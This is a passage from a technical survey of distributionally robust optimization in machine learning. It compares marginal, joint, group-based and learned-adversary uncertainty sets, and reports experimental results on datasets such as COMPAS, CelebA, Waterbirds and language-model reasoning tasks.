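The version that worked best in their simulations replaces the cap at 1 with a limit on the mean square of $h$, which makes the objective an upper bound on the marginal CVaR. The corresponding objective for joint shifts is the chi-squared worst case with $\sqrt{1+\rho}=1/\alpha$, so the radius is $1/\alpha^2-1$. At $\alpha=0.3$ the radius is 10.1, although 2.3 is enough to include every group that makes up 30% of the population.

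The dual shows what the smoothness condition does. The trainer may move an amount of loss $B_{ij}\ge0$ from example $i$ to example $j$, at a price proportional to the distance between them, and then minimises

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-t_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{L}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|\,B_{ij},\qquad t_i=\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji}),$$

where $t_i$ is the net loss moved away from example $i$. Among the 100 nearly identical applicants, moving loss costs almost nothing. The trainer can spread the defaulters' losses of 3.00 over everyone, and each applicant ends up with about 0.20. A high loss that extends over a whole neighbourhood has nowhere cheap to go, so it stays and counts.

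When the constant $L$ is 0, transfers carry no penalty, every loss is levelled to the average, and the objective reduces to ERM. As $L$ grows without limit, the penalty becomes too large for transfers to be used, and the objective becomes joint DRO. There is one transfer variable for every pair of examples, or four million for a training set of 2,000.

The guarantee for this estimator weakens quickly as the number of features $d$ grows. If the expected loss changes smoothly with the features, the excess worst-case loss, measured against the upper bound, shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. Halving this error bound takes 8 times as much data with two features and 2,048 times as much with ten. The opposite error, understating the worst case, shrinks at about $n^{-1/4}$ for any $d$.

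In simulations, marginal DRO did much better than the bound suggests. Duchi and colleagues extended the regression example to as many as 50 features and measured the loss on the worst 5% of feature values. Marginal DRO was clearly better than both alternatives from about 500 examples with 10 features or fewer, but it needed more than 1,000 examples with 50 features. It outperformed joint DRO for values of $L$ spanning several orders of magnitude.

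### Word pairs, wine and recidivism

The first of the three real tasks was to predict how similar two words are in meaning. Thirteen people had rated each pair, so the experimenters could measure expected loss directly. ERM had a low average error but did little better than guessing on about 5% of the test pairs. Joint DRO cut the error on the hardest pairs by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

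For the second task, they trained a model of wine quality on 1,500 red wines and tested it on white ones. White wines aren't a subpopulation of red wines, so no guarantee applies. Marginal DRO still had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO, both on white wines overall and on their worst-predicted subsets. This held for $L$ between 0.1 and 300.

The recidivism task used COMPAS, the dataset of criminal records on which joint DRO also did badly in the noisy-label experiments. For each of seven attributes, Duchi and colleagues divided the test set into people with and without the attribute and recorded the higher of the two error rates, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The table gives ERM's error in percent and the other methods' differences from it in percentage points.

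| Attribute | ERM | Joint, chi-squared | Joint, CVaR | Marginal, $L=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO did worse than ERM on every attribute. Marginal DRO did better than ERM on six of the seven, by one to three points, but not on the split with the highest error. The values of $L$ that worked were 0.01 and 0.001, and setting $L$ to zero would give ERM. These results are strong evidence against the joint ball and modest evidence for the marginal one.

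### Odd combinations of features

A loan file with 30 yes-or-no entries has about a billion possible combinations. The marginal adversary can choose any large enough set of them, however scattered, so the resulting population need not resemble any town, year or group of customers. The adversary can also shift features that would not change in practice.

Suppose that 80% of a lender's applicants are urban and 20% rural, and that half of each group is self-employed. The model's expected losses are 0.1 for urban employees, 0.5 for the urban self-employed, 0.3 for rural employees and 0.7 for the rural self-employed, so the average loss is 0.34. At $\alpha=0.2$, the marginal adversary selects all of the rural self-employed and enough of the urban self-employed to reach 20% of all applicants. The resulting worst-case population is entirely self-employed and has an average loss of 0.60.

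If the lender is worried about a new rural branch, it can let only the region shift. Duchi and colleagues suggest this for image collections drawn mostly from western Europe and the United States, whose developers may care only about performance across places. Let $z$ be the chosen features, and treat everything else, including the remaining features, as part of the label. The adversary then reweights values of $z$, while the distribution of the rest given $z$ stays fixed. The lender's worst case is then the current mix of rural applicants, half of whom are self-employed, with an average loss of 0.50.

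By Jensen's inequality again,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid z]\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell),$$

so each extra feature that may shift makes the worst case the same or higher. The list runs from ERM, where nothing shifts, to the joint ball.

A short list of features also makes estimation easier. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses such a worst case to audit a finished model before deployment. In its two-stage procedure, the number of chosen attributes affects accuracy only by changing how hard it is to predict the model's loss from them.

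The user still has to pick the right features for the adversary to shift. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describes an attempt to pick them from data. A model trained mainly on one age range had to predict income for others, and the adversary could shift only the features that differed most between age groups. Accuracy varied a great deal with the number of features chosen.

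### Shifts that a marginal ball leaves out

The marginal ball can exclude ordinary changes. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a lab test. Half of the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, so 73% of tested patients are sick.

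Suppose testing becomes more common, and doctors test 95% of sick patients and 73% of healthy ones. The share who are sick falls to 57% among tested patients and from 27% to 15% among untested ones. The diseases haven't changed, but the relationship between the features and the label has, so no marginal ball contains this shift.

The joint ball does contain this shift, but it also contains an absurd one, in which a hospital tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. This is the worst case for the model. The adversary creates it by keeping only the 27% of healthy patients who had a test and the 27% of sick patients who did not, and multiplying their weight by 3.7. The resulting divergence is 1.31 for KL and 2.7 for chi-squared. Including every 10% group requires a radius of 2.30 for KL or 9 for chi-squared, so any ball that large also includes this hospital.

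Specifying which variable shifts is not enough to rule out a degenerate worst case. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a method for finding the worst subsample when only user-chosen variables may shift. Thams and colleagues applied a conditional version of this method to the hospital example, letting testing shift within each disease group. For every subsample size below 27%, the worst case was again a hospital that tests only healthy patients.

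Their alternative is to describe the shift with a few parameters. Writing $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $a_y$ for the log-odds that a patient with disease status $y$ gets a test, the shifted testing rate is

$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid y)=\sigma(a_y+\delta_0+\delta_1y).$$

Here $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone and $\delta_1$ changes it further for the sick. With $\delta_1=0$ and $\delta_0$ between $-2$ and 2, the overall testing rate can move from 50% to anywhere between 16% and 84%, but doctors always test sick patients more often than healthy ones. Within this range, the worst case is a fall in testing. A small increase slightly improves the model's performance.

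Finding the worst parameters exactly is hard in general, so Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation. For a single shift $\delta$ in the testing rate, with $O=1$ for patients who had a test and $O=0$ for the rest,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid y)\big]+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,(O-\mathbb{E}[O\mid y])^2\mid y\big)\big].$$

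The first covariance is positive if the model does worse on patients who had a test than on untested patients with the same disease status. More testing then raises the loss. The trainer can estimate both terms from the training data without calculating density ratios, and a standard algorithm finds the maximum when there are many parameters.

They tried this on synthetic faces from a generator trained on CelebA, using 31 parameters that control how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occur in each group. A gender classifier was right on 91.2% of the original images. Under the worst shifts of size 2, its accuracy fell to 87.4% on average. In one typical case, the share of older women who are bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. A developer can read a list of such changes and judge whether they could happen, which is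 not possible with a vector of example weights.

The method audits a model rather than training one. It also depends on the user having observed the relevant variables and specified the right mechanisms. Thams and colleagues warn that if the actual shift is one the user did not specify, the estimated worst case will be too optimistic.

### Comparisons with real shifts

Whether a joint or a marginal ball is closer to reality depends on how populations actually differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied this with tables of census, traffic and taxi data. They trained a model on one population $P$, tested it on another population $Q$, and split the increase in loss into parts. The difficulty is that one can compare labels given features only for people who occur in both populations. They therefore use a shared population $S$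 whose feature density is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the feature densities of $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid x]\big]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell\mid x]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid x]\big]}_{\text{labels given features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell\mid x]\big]}_{\text{features}}.$$

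The weights that turn either population into $S$ come from a classifier trained to predict which population a person belongs to. The table gives the results for eight shifts.

| Task | Trained on → used on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to labels given features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
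| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves because they found so few natural shifts in which changes in the features caused most of the fall in performance. Across 169 pairs of populations where performance fell by more than eight points, changes in the labels given the features were the main cause in about 80%. A marginal ball rules out exactly these changes. Liu and colleagues expect images and text to behave differently, because an image or a text usually contains what a person needs to label it.

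They also checked the demographic splits of older benchmarks, including COMPAS, and found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself. Marginal DRO's gains on COMPAS therefore come from data that fit its main assumption unusually well.

The joint ball allows for label shifts, which are common, but its worst case moves the labels in the wrong way. Namkoong compared the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on California data with data from real states and found that they did not match. Models trained for such a distribution were less accurate even in California. In another test, the experimenters trained tree ensembles, which usually do well on tabular data, on the worst-case distribution from KL-based DRO. On the health insurance task, accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 states but fell sharply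 across the states as a whole.

Namkoong also reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models in which the type of model mattered far more than the uncertainty set, whose effect was inconsistent across prediction tasks. Narrowing the set to the observed change did not make the results consistent. Between Nebraska and Louisiana, the label's dependence on income shifted most, but when the adversary could change the labels only through a few chosen features, the results again varied widely with the features chosen.

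*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which examines another collection of real shifts, concludes that raising accuracy on the original population is likely to raise it on the new one. In Liu and colleagues' data, however, this depended on the type of shift. Accuracy on the younger population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the older one across models and settings, but accuracy in California explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy in Oregon.

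Some newer methods allow the labels to shift but limit the shift using observed data. *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning with Multi-source Data* (2023) requires the distribution of outcomes given features to be a mixture of those in several observed populations. If applicants with a certain file default 3% of the time in one region and 8% in another, the adversary can choose any rate between the two, but not the 50% that a joint ball allowed for the 100 applicants. The lender needs data from more than one region, and the method does not protect against changes outside the observed range.

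Duchi and colleagues take a more general approach to unrecorded causes, such as the closure of a local factory. The user sets a limit $\delta$ on how much such a cause could change the expected loss of people with the same features. In the dual, this adds a fixed penalty proportional to $\delta$ to every transfer of loss, even between applicants with the same features. At $\delta=0$ the method is marginal DRO, and for a very large $\delta$ it is joint DRO. In simulations with a hidden cause, a larger $\delta$ helped when the cause had a larger effect. With real data, the user has to guess the size of that effect.

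Wen and Yang require an uncertainty set to include varied distributions that are each consistent with the training data, and they use generative models to define such a set. According to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), designing practically meaningful uncertainty sets remains an open problem.

Sometimes the trainer can remove the shift instead of defending against it. The California income model had no information about language, and the people it failed on in Puerto Rico worked largely in occupations that depend on language. When Liu and colleagues added a feature for English ability, the model's accuracy in California barely changed, but the accuracy gap between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

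## Restricting the adversary to groups or simple reweightings

A divergence ball limits how much weight the adversary can move, but not which examples it can move the weight to. Several methods restrict the choice of examples instead, allowing large changes in weight as long as the changes follow a pattern that a real shift might have, such as a different mix of known groups. For example, Duchi and colleagues require smooth weights, and Frogner and colleagues hold the feature distribution fixed. Other methods use groups and differ mainly in how much the trainer has to know about the groups in advance.

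### Known groups

Suppose the trainer knows which of $m$ groups each training example belongs to. In group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, the adversary can mix the groups in any proportions $q_1,\dots,q_m$, but the distribution within each group stays fixed. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss in group $g$, then

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)\;\le\;\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

with equality when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The worst case is therefore always a single group in its natural composition, and training minimises that group's average loss. Hu and colleagues' category reweighting has the same structure, with an added divergence limit on the proportions.

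In group DRO on CelebA, the adversary can put all its weight on the smallest of the four groups, the 1,387 photographs of blond men. This multiplies the weight of each photograph in the group by 117, and the KL divergence of the shift is 4.77. A KL ball of the same radius also lets the adversary put 45% of the weight on one photograph, while in group DRO no photograph can have more than 1/1,387 of the weight, or 0.07%.

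The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes a gradient step in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the algorithm's error after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. They found an earlier algorithm, which switched directly to the group with the highest average loss, unstable in some settings. The new algorithm added less than 5% to the running time.

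### Why the penalty mattered

With ordinary training settings, group DRO did not improve accuracy for blond men. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its groups are defined by the correct answer and whether a negation word such as "never" is present.

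| Dataset | Standard: ERM | Group DRO | Strong penalty: ERM | Group DRO | Early stopping: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | – | – | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods fitted almost every training example in every group, so little training loss was left to reweight. The models already classified the blond men in the training set correctly and made errors only on new photographs.

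For CelebA, the strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters was 1,000 times the usual one. It stopped the network from fitting every training example, so the training method affected which ones it got wrong. With ERM, training accuracy in the worst group, blond men, was only 40.4%, while group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 93.4%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of that 93.4% carried over to new images. Neither the penalty nor group DRO worked alone on CelebA. Combining them lowered average accuracy only slightly, to 93.5% from 94.8% for standard ERM. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties gave no improvement, and the gain came from early stopping.

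Small groups still overfit more. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in test than in training for the smallest group (56 training images) and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, and chose $C$ on validation data. The adversary then puts more weight on small groups, even when their training loss is low. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

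A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. With both methods tuned, this came fairly close to group DRO on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%), but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Fixed weights keep favouring a rare group even when its loss is low, whereas the adversary shifts weight to groups with higher loss.

### When the groups are wrong or noisy

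Group DRO protects only the groups specified in advance. The two lending models each make errors on 10% of applicants, one at random and the other on every member of a minority. If the groups are the lender's branches, and the minority makes up a tenth of the applicants at each branch, both models have a 10% error rate in every group, so the objective has the same value for both.

Imprecisely specified groups do less harm than missing ones. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training used the original groups and 37.8% with ERM. But lipstick closely tracks gender in celebrity photographs, so this result is little evidence of what happens when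 the relevant attribute is unrecorded.

Recording group labels costs money, even for the right attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and that practitioners will often have to add these labels by hand or with a tool that searches for suspicious patterns.

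Wrong class labels cause a different problem, because the class usually helps define the group. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land and about 3,500 of landbirds on land. If 1% of the labels flip at random, the group recorded as "waterbirds on land" contains about 55 waterbirds and 35 landbirds, so nearly 40% of it is mislabeled. At 30% noise, it contains about 39 waterbirds and 1,050 landbirds. Two of the four recorded groups then consist almost entirely of landbirds on land, with opposite labels. A model can limit the loss in both only by giving a typical landbird on land a probability near 50% for each label, which is the same no-confidence outcome that an oversized ball produces.

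Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that earlier studies suggest label noise can severely harm many methods for protecting minority groups, whether or not they use group labels.

The method that Jo and colleagues propose takes the loss out of the weighting. It starts from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and builds a reference distribution from it in which the minority groups have most of the weight. It then works out the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference, where the cost is the squared distance between image features and every image has to stay within its recorded class. Each training example gets a score $f_i$, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. The final weights are

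$$w_i\;\propto\;\exp(-f_i/\tau),$$

and the trainer runs ordinary weighted training once. This is the softmax of the KL adversary with a different score and the opposite sign. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird lies far from the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. A real waterbird on land lies close to them and gets a lot, whether or not the model currently predicts it well. Jo and colleagues found that the method outperformed earlier ones both when the noise was spread evenly and when it was confined to the minority groups.

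*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also learns weights from a small set with group labels. With up to 40% of the labels corrupted, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and mislabelled minority examples ended up with weights close to zero. Both methods require the small set to be clean and to contain the right groups, which is much easier to meet than a requirement for clean labels and known groups across the whole training set.

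*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) keeps the adversary and bounds the harm from label noise. The model is a single artificial neuron with squared-error loss, and the adversary can move away from equal group weights, subject to an f-divergence penalty. For a broad family of feature distributions, the algorithm finds a neuron whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, however noisy the labels are. The guarantee weakens as the noise grows, because the best possible loss also rises.

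### Topics found by an algorithm

A large text corpus rarely comes with group labels, but an algorithm can sort its sentences into topics. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) uses topics as groups because CVaR over single sentences failed badly.

They explain the failure with a corpus that has only six possible sentences. Two are reviews and four are news, and reviews make up 10% of the text. One of the six is ungrammatical and extremely rare. A language model gives each sentence $x$ a probability $p_\theta(x)$, and its loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. ERM matches the frequencies in the corpus, so it gives the reviews little probability. CVaR with a small enough $\alpha$ minimises the highest loss. Since the six probabilities must add up to 1, it does this by giving every sentence a probability of one sixth, including the ungrammatical one.

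Topic CVaR applies the cap to topics instead. A topic with a share $p_z$ of the corpus can get at most $p_z/\alpha$ of the weight. The sentences within it keep their relative frequencies, so the ungrammatical sentence stays as rare within its topic as before. If a topic with 10% of the data has the highest loss and $\alpha=0.2$, that topic gets half the weight, and the next-worst topic gets as much of the rest as its own cap allows.

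Topics bring a new difficulty, because some are inherently harder to predict. Suppose that one topic has two equally likely sentences and another has four. Even a model made for one topic alone would have a loss of 0.69 on the first and 1.39 on the second. A single model that equalises the two losses has to give the first topic a total probability of only one third. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of the best possible model for the topic:

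$$\ell(x,z)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p_\theta(x).$$

Averaged over a topic, this loss is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the topic's own, so it measures how much worse the model is than it could be. With this loss, each of the two topics gets a total probability of one half. In practice $p(x\mid z)$ is unknown, so a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it provides an estimate of each topic's difficulty.

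For the experiment, they mixed 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews with varying amounts of news, sorted the mixture into ten topics and tested on new Yelp sentences. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word; lower is better. An ordinary model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32, which rose to 43 when reviews made up only 10% of the training text. Topic CVaR lowered it by 5.5 points, about half of that increase. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data, it lowered perplexity by 4 points.

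Oren and colleagues also removed the topics and ran CVaR over single sentences with $\alpha=0.2$. Perplexity rose above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. They attribute this to a worst case made up of garbled sentences that match no real text. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of collapse in a trained model, since the only change was that the adversary could select single sentences instead of topics. Removing the difficulty correction did less damage, but it made the model concentrate almost entirely on news.

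Training was unstable with $\alpha$ below 0.2, so the researchers used 0.2 even when reviews were 10% of the data, and they gave every topic at least a tenth of its usual weight. Choosing the wrong $\alpha$ made results two to three points worse. A more serious limitation is that the test favored the method. Reviews and news differ in topic, so an algorithm that finds topics was bound to find something close to the right groups.

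### An adversary that models the data

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the fixed groups with a second neural network. Their adversary is a generative model, in this case a language model, that gives a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to each pair of text and label. The weight of a training example is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)},$$

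where $q_{\psi_0}$ is the same kind of model fitted to the original training data.

Their starting point is a KL ball, but they replace the radius with a fixed temperature $\tau$. An unrestricted adversary would then give each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. The generative adversary learns to imitate that distribution by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\big],\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big],$$

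which is ordinary language-model training on reweighted examples. A language model that makes one mislabelled sentence more probable usually makes similar sentences with the same label more probable too, and this ties the weights to patterns in the text.

The restriction is looser than it looks, because a large enough adversary trained for long enough could memorise individual sentences. Michel and colleagues used $\tau=0.01$, so an extra 0.1 of loss multiplies an example's target weight by about 22,000. The distribution that the adversary imitates has therefore already collapsed onto the highest-loss examples, and the model is protected because the adversary follows that distribution slowly and imperfectly.

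They tested the method on three tasks. In BiasedSST, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "so" and a comma to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, to create a shortcut the model could learn. The other two tasks, DWMW17 and FDCL18, use tweets labeled for toxic language and grouped by that label and the variety of English. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

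| Method | BiasedSST | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| Topic CVaR | 5.2 | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| KL without restriction | 28.1 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| Generative adversary | 35.0 | 69.1 | 30.3 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

Topic CVaR barely beat ERM on the first task and did worse than ERM on the other two. Who was at risk depended on an extra "so" or on dialect, and the mix of topics was little help in identifying either. The generative adversary did best among the methods without group labels on all three tasks, although its results on BiasedSST and FDCL18 varied by about ten points between runs. It also lowered average accuracy on BiasedSST from 95.1% to 84.2%.

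Michel and colleagues also made progress on choosing a model without group labels, a problem DORO did not solve. On BiasedSST, the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. They instead save adversaries during training, drop any whose KL divergence exceeds $\log 10$ (the smallest radius that includes every group making up 10% of the data), and keep the checkpoint whose highest loss against the remaining adversaries is lowest. This raised worst-group accuracy to 31.3%, compared with 51.0% for selection with group labels. Hu and colleagues' ranking result does not apply here, because a restricted adversary can't raise the weight of every mistake equally.

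The generative adversary's advantage in the table may come partly from model selection. When every method could use group labels on the validation set, the generative adversary reached 47.6% on FDCL18 and unrestricted KL reached 43.1%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On DWMW17 the gap stayed wide, at 63.1% against 49.4%.

Training two networks against each other is delicate. In a toy problem, training diverged when both players took direct gradient steps, and adding an explicit KL constraint still gave erratic results. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, reports that a later version learns the weights directly, without a generative model, and rescales them within each batch. This version reliably outperformed the other methods and needed little tuning.

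### An adversary that has to be simple

Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, build the restriction into the objective. They assume that a group worth protecting differs from the rest of its class in a simple way, such as the background of a photograph, so they limit the information the adversary can use to describe a group. The trainer fixes a prior $\pi$ over weighting functions before seeing the data. The adversary then chooses a distribution $\delta$ over these functions with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\delta\|\pi)\le\gamma$, and each example receives its average weight under $\delta$. This KL divergence measures how complex the adversary's rule is, not how far $Q$ is from $P$.

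In practice, the adversary is a small model that sees an example's recorded label and the features in the main network's last layer. It outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)\,w(x,y)\big]-\beta\cdot\text{penalty}.$$

Without the penalty, and with a free choice of $w$, the adversary does best by setting $w$ to 1 for every example whose loss exceeds $\eta$ and to 0 for the rest, which gives CVaR. One version uses a linear adversary and penalises the squared norm of its parameters. The other uses a small network that compresses the features into a noisy code, and penalises the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard Gaussian.

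The strength of the penalty matters more than the simple form of the adversary. In binary classification, the network's score is a linear function of the last-layer features, and the score and the label together determine the loss. A linear adversary with large enough parameters can therefore pick out the examples with the highest losses almost exactly as CVaR does, including mislabelled ones. The penalty prevents this by keeping the parameters small, so the weights change only gradually with the features. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' experiments, in which the share of real minority examples among those with the highest weights fell towards the level of plain CVaR as the penalty was weakened.

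The next table compares worst-group test accuracy in percent. "Just Train Twice" trains one model, raises the weight of the examples that model got wrong, and trains another.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Simple adversary, parameter penalty | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
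| Simple adversary, noisy code | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

On CelebA, the simple adversary closed about two thirds of the gap between CVaR and group DRO. Just Train Twice did the same without limiting which mistakes it upweights, so the constraint wasn't necessary for good results on these data. When Setlur and colleagues flipped training labels at random, however, the simple adversary kept a clearly higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR or Just Train Twice on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

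These figures also depend on group labels in the validation set. Tuning each method by average accuracy alone lowered the two simple adversaries by about 25 points on CelebA, to 52.4% and 55.8%, though both were still far above CVaR's 33.6%. Group labels for a tenth of the validation examples brought them back to about 80%. The more recent *ProME* (2026), which builds its own groups, treats choosing the groups and choosing the model as one problem, since both choices have to suit the model that will be deployed.

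### Minorities that are not simple

A simple adversary can miss a group that a simple rule does not describe. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on young urban and old rural applicants and a loss of 0 on young rural and old urban ones, and that the four groups are equally large. If each applicant's weight is the sum of a term for age and a term for region, the expected loss is 0.5 under every reweighting. Extra weight for the young, for example, is split equally between young urban applicants, whose loss is 1, and young rural applicants, whose loss is 0. Setlur and colleagues' linear adversary passes its sum through an S-shaped curve, which lets it isolate one of the four groups if its parameters are large, but a strong penalty on those parameters keeps it close to the additive case. The network's own features may already encode the combination of age and region, in which case the problem disappears.

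The two simple adversaries did about as well as group DRO in the one test of combinations of two attributes. Setlur and colleagues divided CivilComments into 72 groups, some of them defined by a pair of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Worst-group accuracy was 62.9% and 62.5% for the two simple adversaries, 63.0% for group DRO and 56.5% for CVaR.

The restriction gave no clear benefit when the test data came from new places or times. On satellite images taken after the training period, models trained against the simple adversaries reached 31.8% and 32.3% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 32.4% for ERM. On tissue slides from new hospitals, they reached 70.4% and 71.2%, compared with 70.6% for ERM. Reweighting the training data could not give more weight to slides from these hospitals, because the training data had none. CVaR and group DRO did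 worse than ERM on both datasets.

### Groups of prompts in language-model training

Researchers have recently applied group DRO to training language models on reasoning problems. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic checker marks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts, and re-sorts them as the model improves. The adversary tracks a smoothed average loss $S_b$ for each group $b$ and weights the group by $\exp(\eta_q S_b)$, up to a cap. With $B$ groups, the corresponding soft objective is within $\log B/\eta_q$ of the worst group's loss.

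They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The chance of solving a test problem in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest, with each run measured at its best checkpoint. A second method, which keeps the weights unchanged and gives some groups more attempts within the same total, did about as well. The gains may therefore come as much from concentrating effort where the model can still learn as from robustness.

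An adversary restricted to groups can still concentrate its weight too much. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, a version that grouped problems by class put nearly all its weight on about 12 groups and reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.7%. The smoothed version spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. Ordinary training reached 33.9%.

Grouping problems by difficulty also groups them by loss, so problems with a wrong answer key should gather in the hardest group. The learning rule scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for the same problem, so if every attempt fails, all the scores are zero. The adversary's weight then multiplies zero, and the problem affects the model only through the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. This incidental safeguard doesn't cover a problem with a wrong key that the model sometimes matches by mistake,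 because its scores are not all zero.

### Sets defined by their effect on decisions

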